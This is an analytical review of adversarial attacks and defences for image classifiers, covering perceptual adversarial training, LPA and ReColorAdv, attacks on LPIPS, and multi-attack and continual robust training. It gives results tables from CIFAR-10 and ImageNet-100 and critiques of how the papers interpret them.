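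Here zᵢ is the logit of label i and y is the correct label, so M is positive when the classifier makes a mistake. The penalty is zero within the bound and grows in proportion to any excess over it.

The search runs as follows:

1. Add faint random noise to the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the whole expression and scale it to length 1.
3. Make a small trial move in that direction to estimate how quickly the LPIPS distance grows.
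4. Choose the real move so that it covers a set LPIPS distance. This distance starts at ε and shrinks to ε/10 over the 40 steps.
5. If the final image is outside the bound, multiply λ by ten. Run the steps again, for five rounds in all.
6. If the image is still outside, project it back.

If a trial move of pixel length 0.1 changes the LPIPS distance by 0.02, an LPIPS step of 0.5 needs a pixel length of about 2.5. The same LPIPS step needs a much shorter pixel length in directions where the activations change quickly.

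The penalty weight λ starts at 0.01 and can reach 100. An image 0.1 outside the bound loses 0.001 from its score at the lowest weight and 10 at the highest. The bound therefore has almost no effect in the first round, and later rounds move the image back towards it.

M can keep improving after the classifier's first mistake, unlike the margin term in ReColorAdv. LPA therefore keeps searching for images that the classifier mislabels with more confidence, and these should be harder training examples.

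Laidlaw and colleagues also adapted PGD to LPIPS. Their Perceptual PGD, or PPGD, works out the best small step δ whose effect on the activations stays within a limit η. If J is the matrix that describes how the activations respond to each pixel value, the problem and its solution are

$$\max_\delta \; (\nabla M)^\top \delta \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta, \qquad \delta^* \propto (J^\top J)^{-1} \nabla M$$

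The solution favours changes that raise M a lot but barely alter the activations. Inverting the matrix exactly would take too long, so PPGD approximates the solution with five iterations of a standard method for linear equations. PPGD was weaker than LPA in the main tests.

The final projection method also affects the results. One method moves the image straight back towards the original until it meets the bound, and the other uses Newton's method to look for a nearby point within the bound. Against one PAT-trained network on ImageNet-100, LPA left 4.2% accuracy with the first method and 2.4% with the second. PPGD left 45.2% and 28.7% respectively.

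### A faster attack for training

LPA takes up to 200 steps per image, which is too slow for training, so training uses Fast-LPA, which takes ten. Fast-LPA raises λ steadily from about 1 to 10 during a single round and omits the projection. When the classifier's own activations are used to measure distance, Fast-LPA needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for ten-step PGD. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four GPUs for ImageNet-100.

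Without a projection, some training images end up outside the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the effect of this on CIFAR-10. They also tested another shortcut, in which PAT normally attacks only the training images that the classifier already labels correctly, to preserve clean accuracy and save time. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the union covers ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

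| Training attack | Clean | ReColorAdv | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bound 0.5 | 82.4 | 71.0 | 46.4 | 21.9 |
| With projection, bound 0.5 | 83.9 | 73.3 | 17.9 | 5.8 |
| Standard, bound 0.4 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Every image attacked, bound 0.5 | 74.5 | 66.4 | 56.6 | 26.8 |

Accuracy under ReColorAdv varied by no more than 7 points, but union accuracy ranged from 4.9% to 26.8%, rising and falling with accuracy under StAdv. PAT's resistance to recolouring is therefore fairly stable, while its resistance to bending depends heavily on how much the training images differ from the originals.

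### Measuring distance with the classifier or with AlexNet

The network that supplies the LPIPS activations can be the classifier being trained or a separate one. If it is the classifier, the meaning of the bound shifts during training as the weights change. The bound still has some meaning from the start, because LPIPS tracks human judgements of similarity to some extent even with random weights. The version with a separate network uses a fixed AlexNet already trained to classify the same images.

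AlexNet and a PAT-trained ResNet-50 measure distance on different scales. Across the four CIFAR-10 test attacks, adversarial images were on average 1.13 from their originals by AlexNet's measure and 0.88 by the ResNet-50's. Laidlaw and colleagues set the training bound at 1 for AlexNet and 0.5 for the self-measured version. The average test image was therefore 13% beyond the AlexNet bound and 76% beyond the self-measured one, though training without projection made the real limits looser than these nominal bounds.

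This difference in reach largely explains why the AlexNet version had the higher union accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the researchers lowered its bound to 0.7, its union accuracy fell from 27.8% to 16.7% and its accuracy under ReColorAdv rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, close to the self-measured version's 71.0%. They describe the average test attack as about 80% beyond the 0.7 bound, but their figure for that average, 1.13, is only 61% above it.

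### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The main experiments used ResNet-50. ReColorAdv had the usual cap of 0.06 on both datasets. The CIFAR-10 union covers the four attacks listed above, and the ImageNet-100 union adds a JPEG attack. LPA has a bound of 0.5, measured with AlexNet. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA | ImageNet-100 clean | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
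|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 89.1 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 85.0 | 53.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 75.3 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.1 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | 93.4 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT, self-measured | 82.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 | 2.1 | 72.6 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
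| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 | 75.7 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

Training on ReColorAdv barely reduced accuracy on clean images, and on ImageNet-100 the classifier was one point more accurate on them than the ordinary network. But the training gave it little protection against other attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 8.5% under ℓ∞ noise, 3.9% under ℓ2 noise and 0% under StAdv. On ImageNet-100, it was at most 0.2% under every other attack tested.

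The self-measured version of PAT, by contrast, lost 12 to 17 points of clean accuracy but resisted every attack in the union to some degree. On ImageNet-100, its union accuracy was 32.5%, more than twice that of the best alternative, ℓ2 training.

Manifold regularisation, a defence from Jin and Rinard, did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10 without training on adversarial images. It discourages a network from changing its internal activation pattern when random noise is added to the image. Its accuracy was 72.1% on clean images, 63.1% under ReColorAdv and 21.2% under the union of attacks. A generally smoother network can evidently resist recolouring without any search for harmful colours during training.

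### Why the ranking reversed

On CIFAR-10, PAT gave higher accuracy under ReColorAdv than training on ReColorAdv itself (71.0% against 65.0%), which surprised Laidlaw and colleagues. They suggested that a classifier trained on a wider range of changes generalises better to new images, even under a single attack. To test this, they doubled ReColorAdv's bound during training. Accuracy under the attack at its original bound rose to 81.2%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.0%. Doubling the bound in StAdv training similarly raised accuracy under StAdv from 53.9% to 76.1%.

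This supports their suggestion but removes much of PAT's apparent advantage against recolouring, because training on larger recolourings worked better than training on many kinds of change. Training on larger recolourings still gave no union accuracy, so PAT keeps its advantage there.

The experiment does not explain the reversal on ImageNet-100. Because clean accuracies differ, a useful comparison is the share of correctly labelled images that remained correct under ReColorAdv. This is the accuracy under ReColorAdv divided by the clean accuracy, both taken from the table.

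| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 70% | 77% |
| PAT, self-measured | 86% | 62% |
| ℓ∞ | 63% | 46% |

Training on ReColorAdv worked slightly better on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, but the fall in PAT's share was larger. The share for ℓ∞ training also fell, so the cause is probably not specific to LPIPS.

The classification task may be one cause. ImageNet-100 has a hundred classes, some of which look much alike, and colour may matter more for telling them apart. If so, general robustness would protect less well against a colour attack than training on that attack would.

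Another is the size of the recolourings. In the human study, workers noticed ReColorAdv at this cap far more often than the other attacks at their medium bounds, so many of the recoloured photographs were probably too far from the originals for PAT to protect well against them. Testing PAT with several training bounds on ImageNet-100 could show how much this matters.

### From 45.8% to 65.0%

In 2019, Laidlaw and Feizi's classifier trained on ReColorAdv kept only 45.8% accuracy under that attack, less than a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks. In the later paper, the ReColorAdv-trained classifier kept 65.0% and outperformed the ℓ∞-trained one.

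A shorter attack can explain only a little of the improvement. The 2019 test ran for 300 steps, while the later paper reports 200 and its released commands for CIFAR-10 use 100. But the 2019 classifier scored only 50.2% even at 100 steps. Results on other classifiers also don't suggest that the later attack was weaker. Accuracy after ℓ∞ training was 50.6% at 300 steps in 2019 and 54.5% in the later paper, and the undefended network's accuracy fell lower than before, to 0.4%.

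The network and its training are better explanations. The later ResNet-50 has 23.5 million parameters, about fifty times as many as a standard ResNet-32. It trained for 100 passes through the data in batches of 50, or about 100,000 weight updates. The 2019 classifier's 50 extra passes, in batches of 500, amount to between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, depending on how the researchers counted a pass. The earlier classifier may have been too small or have stopped learning too soon.

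The later training attack used ten steps per image, down from 100 in 2019, so a longer search during training does not explain the gain. At the old step size of 0.001, ten steps could move a colour by at most about 0.01, a sixth of the cap. The later training must have used larger steps, or doubling the bound would hardly have mattered. No experiment separates the effects of network size, training length and step size.

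### The attack that defeats PAT

LPA, a single attack with an LPIPS bound, cut the self-measured PAT classifier's accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 2.4%, compared with 32.5% against the union of five attacks. The highest accuracy against LPA on CIFAR-10 was 9.8%.

PAT trains on an attack closely related to LPA but gives little protection against LPA itself, partly because of how distance is measured. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured LPA's bound with the classifier's own activations instead of AlexNet's, a PAT-trained network kept between 39.6% and 53.8% accuracy, depending on the projection. They halved the bound to 0.25 for this test because distances from ResNet-50 are about half as large. The network had learned to resist changes that were small by its own measure, but AlexNet's bound also allowed changes that were not.

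LPA's images are also harder to spot than ReColorAdv's for the damage they do. In the human study, each attack faced a classifier trained to resist it:

| Attack | Bound | Noticed (%) | Fooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 0.03 | 14 | 14.8 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42 | 30.8 |
| PPGD | 0.5 | 9 | 68.6 |
| LPA | 0.25 | 14 | 76.5 |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27 | 98.4 |
| LPA | 1 | 45 | 100.0 |

When people noticed 14% of the changes, LPA fooled its classifier five times as often as ReColorAdv did. But at a bound of 0.5, people noticed more than a quarter of LPA's changes, which is too many to call the attack imperceptible, as the paper does.

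### Can an attacker fool LPIPS itself?

A bound based on a neural network shares that network's weaknesses. LPIPS may give a large distance to a change that people barely notice, so PAT leaves it out of training. It may also give a small distance to an obvious change, so PAT trains on images that no longer look like the original.

To find changes that LPIPS exaggerates, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for ℓ∞ noise of at most 0.05 that maximised the LPIPS distance. The distance exceeded 0.5 on almost every ImageNet-100 validation image, which they took as the point where people start to see a difference.

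They consider noise of this size nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, and workers in the earlier human study noticed ℓ∞ attacks in 39% of pairs at only 8/255. The large LPIPS distances for these images were therefore partly justified, and a proper test would have included human judgements of them.

A second test used the human judgements behind LPIPS, in which people decided which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. LPIPS's agreement with these judgements fell by up to 15 percentage points under noise of up to 8/255. On the outputs of colourisation programs, agreement fell from 65.5% to 54.8% when the attacker altered both patches, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

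Ghazanfari and colleagues then made a more robust metric, R-LPIPS. They kept AlexNet's activations and relearned only the channel weights, using attacked images during training. On the colourisation outputs, the new weights did not consistently improve agreement. It rose to 59.5% when both versions were attacked, but when only the first was attacked it was 58.0%, slightly below the 58.7% for ordinary LPIPS.

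On CIFAR-10, replacing LPIPS with R-LPIPS in the two perceptual attacks lowered the accuracy of the AlexNet version of PAT from 26.6% to 4.3% under PPGD and from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA. The accuracy of the self-measured version fell to 3.1% under PPGD and 0.0% under LPA.

These figures are weaker evidence against PAT than they appear. Both bounds were 0.5, but LPIPS and R-LPIPS have different scales. Noise with an LPIPS distance above 0.5 had a very small R-LPIPS distance, so an R-LPIPS bound of 0.5 probably allows much larger changes. The claim that people cannot see the changes rests on sample pictures. The researchers did not train a classifier within an R-LPIPS bound, leaving that to future work.

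*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) argues that more accurate and robust metrics could lead to stronger defences. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also reports that attacks can fool both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer metric that combines three networks and matches human judgements of similarity more closely. The paper builds its own metrics on versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks.

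In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a metric with provable guarantees. Their network is 1-Lipschitz, so if an image changes by 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, its features move by at most 0.5.

Such a guarantee is of limited use against recolouring, because a faint tint over a whole photograph has a large ℓ2 length. Lightening every value in a 224 by 224 image by 15/255 gives a length of about 23. The largest ℓ2 bound in the human study was 9.4, and workers noticed about half of the changes made at that bound.

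### Variation regularisation

Dai and colleagues improved PAT's results without replacing LPIPS. They reasoned that an unseen attack does less damage if it cannot move a network's features far, and defined the variation of a feature extractor h over a threat model N as

$$V(h, N) = \mathbb{E}\, \max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2$$

For each image, this is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions. Suppose S is the threat model used in training and T is a broader one that includes it. The worst image in S also belongs to T, so its features lie within the variation over T of the features of any other image in T. If the rest of the network can magnify that difference by at most σ and the loss by at most ρ, the average losses L_T and L_S satisfy

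$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\, V(h, T)$$

A designer who doesn't know T cannot measure the variation over it, so the method adds the variation over S to the training loss. This assumes that the variation over T is small when the variation over S is small. Dai and colleagues proved such a link for linear features and pixel-distance bounds, but not for neural networks or recolouring. They also caution that the bound on the loss can be loose.

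They tested the penalty on the logits of CIFAR-10 models trained with PAT, using AlexNet to measure perceptual distance. The results without the penalty at a training bound of 1 come from the original PAT paper.

| Training bound | Penalty weight | Clean | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 86.6 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 60.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 86.9 | 34.9 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
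| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 31.4 | 44.9 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 29.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 71.6 | 28.7 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 70.7 | 28.8 | 30.8 |

At the smaller bound, the penalty raised accuracy under ReColorAdv from 60.8% to 80.5%, nearly matching the 81.2% from training on ReColorAdv at double strength. The classifier trained with the penalty also kept 24.9% accuracy against the union of attacks, but it lost some resistance to ℓ∞ noise.

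Part of the 80.5% may be due to a weakness in the test. A network trained to keep its logits steady may have smaller margins, and ReColorAdv's fixed smoothness penalty restricts the attack more when margins are small. Running the attack with a lower smoothness weight would test this explanation. Repeated runs are also needed to check the sudden jump between penalty weights of 0.05 and 0.1.

The same paper tests classifiers trained on ℓ∞ noise against the ℓ∞ attack alone and against both that attack and ReColorAdv, where an image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under both. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 47.47% in each case, so ReColorAdv fooled the classifier only on images where the ℓ∞ attack also succeeded.

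With ℓ2 training on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, by contrast, adding ReColorAdv lowered accuracy from 84.99% to 72.15%. Whether recolouring exposes new errors therefore depends on the training and the images. Neither test covers an attacker who applies noise and recolouring to the same picture.

### PAT in a wider benchmark

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) compared 16 CIFAR-10 defences under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. ReColorAdv was one of the nine, with caps of up to 0.1. For each attack, they divided a defence's accuracy by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack and expressed the result as a percentage.

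PAT came sixth by its average score. By its worst score across all the attacks, it came second with 3.04, behind the version with variation regularisation (3.30), which three of the benchmark's authors had developed. Every defence in the benchmark, including these two, did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. Elastic distortions and StAdv, which move pixels, were generally the hardest to resist.

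In further tests with PAT, more computing power did not reliably improve results. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. A million synthetic training images improved the average score but made little difference to the worst score.

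## Training against several attacks, together or in sequence

PAT gives some protection against recolouring without training on it. A designer who knows about ReColorAdv can instead train on it directly, along with attacks that add noise or bend the image. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way keep about 30% to 40% accuracy when the attacker can use the most effective of four attacks on each image. Their resistance to ReColorAdv seems to come mostly from training on the other attacks.

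### Average, maximum and random strategies

With several training attacks, the designer has to decide which attacked version of each image the classifier learns from. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies in 2019, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used as baselines for PAT. For m training images and a set K of known attacks, the average and maximum strategies minimise

$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{m|K|}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{P \in K} L\big(h(P(x_i)), y_i\big), \qquad L_{\text{max}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{P \in K} L\big(h(P(x_i)), y_i\big)$$

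Here h is the classifier and P(xᵢ) is the image that attack P makes from xᵢ. A random strategy, which takes less computation, draws one attack for each batch.

Suppose a photograph has a loss of 0.2 after noise is added, 0.5 after bending and 2.3 after recolouring. The average strategy trains on all three versions, with a mean loss of 1.0. The maximum strategy trains only on the recoloured version, because it has the highest loss. The random strategy trains on one version, chosen at random for each batch. All three strategies apply only one kind of change to each training image, whereas Laidlaw and Feizi's combined training in 2019 applied several to the same image.

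The average and maximum strategies run every attack on every image. With four ten-step attacks, they take 40 search steps per image, compared with ten for the random strategy. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) compared the three strategies on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Their attacks were ℓ2 noise of length 0.5, ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, StAdv, and ReColorAdv at its usual cap of 0.06.

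| Strategy | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.77 | 68.55 | 41.97 | 39.55 | 67.93 | 30.39 | 51.55 |
| Maximum | 84.30 | 57.62 | 41.69 | 52.30 | 65.10 | 37.44 | 61.09 |
| Random | 86.32 | 65.87 | 35.04 | 47.82 | 68.35 | 30.76 | 13.15 |

The maximum strategy had the best union accuracy because it trains against whichever attack does the most damage to each image. Compared with the average strategy, its accuracy was 11 points lower under ℓ2 noise and 13 points higher under StAdv. The random strategy matched the average strategy's union accuracy in about a quarter of the time. Accuracy under ReColorAdv hardly depended on the strategy.

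### Attacks that become known one after another

Dai and colleagues study a defender who learns of new attacks over time, after deploying a classifier. Each new attack starts a grace period for updating the model. The union loss must stay below a loose limit during that period and a stricter one afterwards.

Retraining from scratch may take too long, so the defender fine-tunes the deployed model instead. In the experiments, initial training on one attack took 100 passes through the data, and each new attack brought ten more passes at a low learning rate. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the attacks for those extra passes:

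- Use only the newest attack.
- Apply the maximum strategy to all the attacks known so far.
- Draw one known attack per batch, with a probability proportional to its recent average loss. If three attacks have recent losses of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4, they supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the batches. Croce and Hein introduced this error-weighted sampling in 2022 for pixel noise.

### A penalty on how far attacks move the logits

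Dai and colleagues also add a penalty to both the initial training and the fine-tuning. It measures the greatest distance between an image's clean logits and its logits under attack:

$$R(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in C(x)} \|h(\tilde{x}) - h(x)\|_2$$

C(x) is the set of images that the current attack can make from x. Training minimises the usual loss on attacked images plus λ times the average of R over the training images. In the earlier cat example, recolouring changed the "cat" and "dog" logits from 7.2 and 5.1 to 5.0 and 5.4. If the other logits stayed the same, the distance between the original and recoloured logits is 2.22, and a λ of 0.5 adds 1.11 to the image's loss. To save time, the search for the furthest logits takes a single step, which for ReColorAdv adjusts the colour function to increase this distance.

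TRADES has a similar penalty but compares the predicted probabilities. Variation regularisation, the 2022 addition to PAT, measures the distance between two attacked versions of an image. This distance is at least as large as this penalty and at most twice its size.

The theorem behind the penalty bounds the difference between the average losses that any two attacks cause on one classifier. The bound is a constant times the sum of two distances, plus an allowance for sampling error. Each distance is the furthest that one of the attacks can move the logits, averaged over images. If both distances are small, a classifier that resists one attack must resist the other almost as well. Unlike the 2022 bound, this one does not require one threat model to contain the other.

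The theorem gives a defender limited assurance, because training reduces the distance for the known attack but may leave the distance for a future attack large. It also assumes a loss that has an upper limit and does not jump when the logits change slightly. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, and a simple count of errors jumps whenever the predicted label changes.

### Where the 5.48-point gain comes from

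Dai and colleagues introduced the four attacks in two different orders. The table gives union accuracy over all four attacks on CIFAR-10 after each stage, with error-weighted sampling. In the early stages, the union includes attacks that the classifier has not yet been trained on.

| Newest attack, ℓ2-first order | No penalty | Penalty | Newest attack, ℓ∞-first order | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
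| ℓ2 | 1.24 | 31.27 | ℓ∞ | 11.90 | 29.87 |
| StAdv | 13.80 | 15.29 | StAdv | 39.01 | 44.03 |
| ℓ∞ | 28.63 | 35.52 | ReColorAdv | 37.01 | 40.69 |
| ReColorAdv | 29.44 | 34.92 | ℓ2 | 37.23 | 38.24 |

The paper's headline gain of 5.48 points is the difference between 29.44% and 34.92% at the end of the ℓ2-first order. At the end of the ℓ∞-first order, the gain was only 1.01 points. The paper's introduction names three attacks, but the 5.48-point gain covers all four.

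The penalty had its largest effect in initial training. When ℓ2 noise was the only training attack, the penalty raised accuracy from 2.08% to 48.23% under StAdv and from 44.94% to 65.46% under ReColorAdv. Fine-tuning on three more attacks then added less than 4 points to the union accuracy.

Fine-tuning with the maximum strategy and no penalty reached 36.02% in the ℓ2-first order, slightly more than the penalised method, and both took about 27 hours including initial training. The penalised method responded faster to each new attack, with a final update that took 3.35 hours instead of 8.45. In the ℓ∞-first order, maximum fine-tuning reached 41.48%, more than maximum training from scratch, in less than half the time.

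Results on other datasets were mixed. In the ℓ2-first order, the penalty raised final union accuracy from 36.31% to 42.62% on ImageNette but lowered it from 10.57% to 8.11% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Maximum training from scratch did better on both, reaching 55.31% on ImageNette and 18.74% on CIFAR-100.

Differences of a few points may also be unreliable. Two of the paper's ℓ2-trained classifiers without the penalty had nearly the same clean accuracy, 91.17% and 91.08%, but scored 44.94% and 33.69% under ReColorAdv. The tests ran ReColorAdv for only 20 steps, and a longer search might lower the scores, as it did in 2019.

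### What fine-tuning on recolouring did to earlier robustness

In the ℓ2-first order, the classifier trains on ReColorAdv last, after the other three attacks. The next table shows its accuracies before and after that update.

| Fine-tuning method | Stage | Clean | ReColorAdv | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | Before | 87.99 | 63.46 | 70.53 | 41.63 | 11.17 | 7.74 |
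| | After | 90.41 | 69.03 | 66.47 | 29.60 | 3.93 | 2.49 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | Before | 88.74 | 68.62 | 69.15 | 42.08 | 47.33 | 36.62 |
| | After | 90.45 | 69.26 | 61.58 | 27.43 | 25.77 | 19.20 |
| Error-weighted, with penalty | Before | 86.57 | 72.16 | 67.99 | 36.59 | 61.55 | 35.52 |
| | After | 87.62 | 72.35 | 68.14 | 36.39 | 58.50 | 34.92 |

Fine-tuning on recolouring alone removed much of the robustness gained earlier. With the penalty, it raised accuracy under ReColorAdv by less than a percentage point and cut union accuracy almost in half. The loss was greater without the penalty in the sequence that began with ℓ∞ attacks, where accuracy under StAdv fell from 55.88% to 12.77%. Clean accuracy rose by 10 percentage points in the same update, which suggests that the network was becoming more like one trained without attacks.

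Error-weighted sampling avoided most of this loss because it kept training the network on the older attacks. With the penalty, updating the classifier on recoloured images this way barely improved its accuracy under ReColorAdv, because that was already 72.16% before it had seen any. Without the penalty, the same update raised accuracy from 62.52% to 68.05%.

In the ℓ∞-first sequence on CIFAR-10, the classifier reached 44.03% union accuracy after training on only ℓ∞ noise and StAdv, the highest in either sequence. Adding recolouring and then ℓ2 noise lowered it to 38.24%. A defender who learns of a new recolouring attack should therefore test the deployed model against it before deciding whether to fine-tune.

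### Which training carries over to ReColorAdv

Dai and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on one attack each and tested them against many others. In the table below, Gabor noise is a texture of short wavy stripes, and the last column shows results with the logit penalty added (λ = 0.5).

| Trained on | Clean, no penalty | ReColorAdv, no penalty | ReColorAdv, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
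| ReColorAdv | 93.61 | 67.48 | 73.79 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 85.53 | 56.27 | 61.02 |
| JPEG | 90.26 | 34.74 | 46.74 |
| ℓ2 noise | 91.08 | 33.69 | 51.04 |
| Pixelation | 94.76 | 8.87 | 19.85 |
| StAdv | 87.12 | 5.69 | 5.09 |
| Gabor noise | 94.08 | 4.43 | 56.04 |
| Simulated snow | 95.89 | 2.63 | 15.16 |

As in 2019, ℓ∞ training protected well against recolouring, while StAdv training barely helped. The gap between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training is partly due to the chosen bounds. The ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 allows changes whose ℓ2 length is more than three times the ℓ2 bound of 0.5. In Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where the ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained classifiers had similar clean accuracies, their accuracies under ReColorAdv were almost equal.

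The penalty raised the Gabor-trained classifier's accuracy under ReColorAdv by more than 50 points, which looks suspicious because its accuracy was still only 0.03% under ℓ∞ noise and 1.57% under ℓ2 noise. As with variation regularisation, smaller logit margins may have weakened the attack. But accuracy also rose by more than 20 points under JPEG and pixelation, so the classifier may have gained some real robustness too.

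Penalising the effect of random noise on the logits also worked, and it required no search for the worst change. Adding a Gaussian noise penalty to ℓ∞ training gave 70.49% accuracy under ReColorAdv, more than unpenalised training on ReColorAdv itself, but clean accuracy fell from 85.53% to 80.65%. Random-noise penalties were less useful for later updates and often lowered union accuracy there.

### ImageNet-UA and the preference for ℓ2 training

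*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces ImageNet-UA, which tests classifiers on attacks they are not supposed to have been trained on. The first version had six attacks: ℓ1 noise (which limits the total size of the changes), elastic warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise. The later version has eight core attacks. Neither set includes a recolouring attack.

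For each attack A, the benchmark measures a classifier's accuracy at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆ and compares it with the best accuracy, ATA, that training on that attack achieves:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A, \epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A, \epsilon_k)}$$

The final score is the mean over the six attacks. Kang and colleagues use several attack strengths because results at only one can be misleading. In their tests, an ℓ2-trained classifier appeared to resist slight elastic warping but failed against stronger warping.

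On ImageNet-100, ordinary training had an overall score of 14.0, the best ℓ∞-trained classifier 42.3 and the best ℓ2-trained one 50.7. The researchers therefore proposed ℓ2 training as the baseline to beat. Raising the ℓ∞ training bound from 4 to 32 improved resistance to ℓ∞ noise but lowered the overall score from 42.3 to 31.8. ℓ2 training did better only at larger bounds, and at about 84% clean accuracy the two kinds of training scored roughly the same.

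A defender worried about recolouring has little reason to follow this recommendation of ℓ2 training. ReColorAdv results favour ℓ∞ training or show little difference, and the benchmark cannot detect a weakness to recolouring. ℓ2 training also does not always give better results. In Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, average accuracy over the eight later attacks was 51.4% after ℓ∞ training and 49.6% after ℓ2 training.

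### Training on composed colour changes

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, train on colour changes that resemble the controls in a photo editor. On CIFAR-10, their attack may combine six changes on the same image:

| Change | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Hue | Any turn of the colour wheel |
| Saturation | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Brightness | Raised or lowered by up to 0.2 on a 0–1 scale |
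| Contrast | Values multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | Up to 10 degrees either way |
| ℓ∞ noise | Up to 8/255 |

The first four changes each apply one function to every pixel, and so does any combination of them. Together they form a functional colour attack with four parameters.

The order of the changes affects the result. Raising a value of 0.5 by 0.2 and then multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.91, while multiplying first gives 0.85. Six changes have 720 orders, too many to try on every image, so the attack gives each change a weight for each position in the sequence and blends the results according to those weights. It uses gradients to raise the weights that increase the loss, then converts the weights into a single order. For a given order, it optimises each change in turn with a version of PGD.

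Generalised adversarial training (GAT) starts with a classifier already trained against ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tunes it on these images, with the attacks applied in random or optimised order. Training from scratch was unstable. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on eight GPUs took 16 hours with random ordering and 28 hours with optimised ordering. The table gives the accuracies.

| Training | Clean | Hue | Brightness | All except noise | All six | ℓ∞ noise |
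|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 81.8 | 92.1 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 87.0 | 70.8 | 77.0 | 21.3 | 3.7 | 49.2 |
| PAT, self-measured | 82.4 | 64.3 | 72.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 28.8 |
| GAT, random order | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 18.8 | 38.7 |
| GAT, optimised order | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 66.6 | 21.8 | 41.9 |

Both ℓ∞ training and PAT improved resistance to ReColorAdv, but here they did worse than ordinary training on every test without noise. Their lower clean accuracy does not explain this, because the hue attack also fooled them on a larger share of the images they had labelled correctly: 19.3% for the ℓ∞-trained classifier and 23.0% and 27.7% for the PAT classifiers, compared with 14.4% for the ordinary one. A classifier can evidently resist small, flexible recolourings and still be vulnerable to large, simple ones.

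GAT cut the hue attack's success rate to about 2%, but the attack was probably weak. It fooled the ordinary classifier about as often as a single random hue shift did in Hosseini and Poovendran's work. Each step changes the hue by at least 45 degrees under the published formula, so the search covers only a few hues. An attacker could instead try every degree, since a hue shift has only one parameter.

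Random colour changes provided part of GAT's benefit. Hsiung and colleagues altered the training images once at random, without searching for adversarial rotations or colours, and then fine-tuned a TRADES network on them with ordinary adversarial training. The network's accuracy under the five changes without noise rose from 8.1% to 47.5%, while GAT reached 67.8% on the same kind of network.

In their attack experiments, optimising the six changes one at a time fooled the ℓ∞-trained classifier on 95.8% of correctly labelled images, but optimising them all together fooled it on only 72.0%. Laidlaw and Feizi optimised the parts of their combined attacks together, so optimising them one at a time might have lowered their classifiers' accuracy further.

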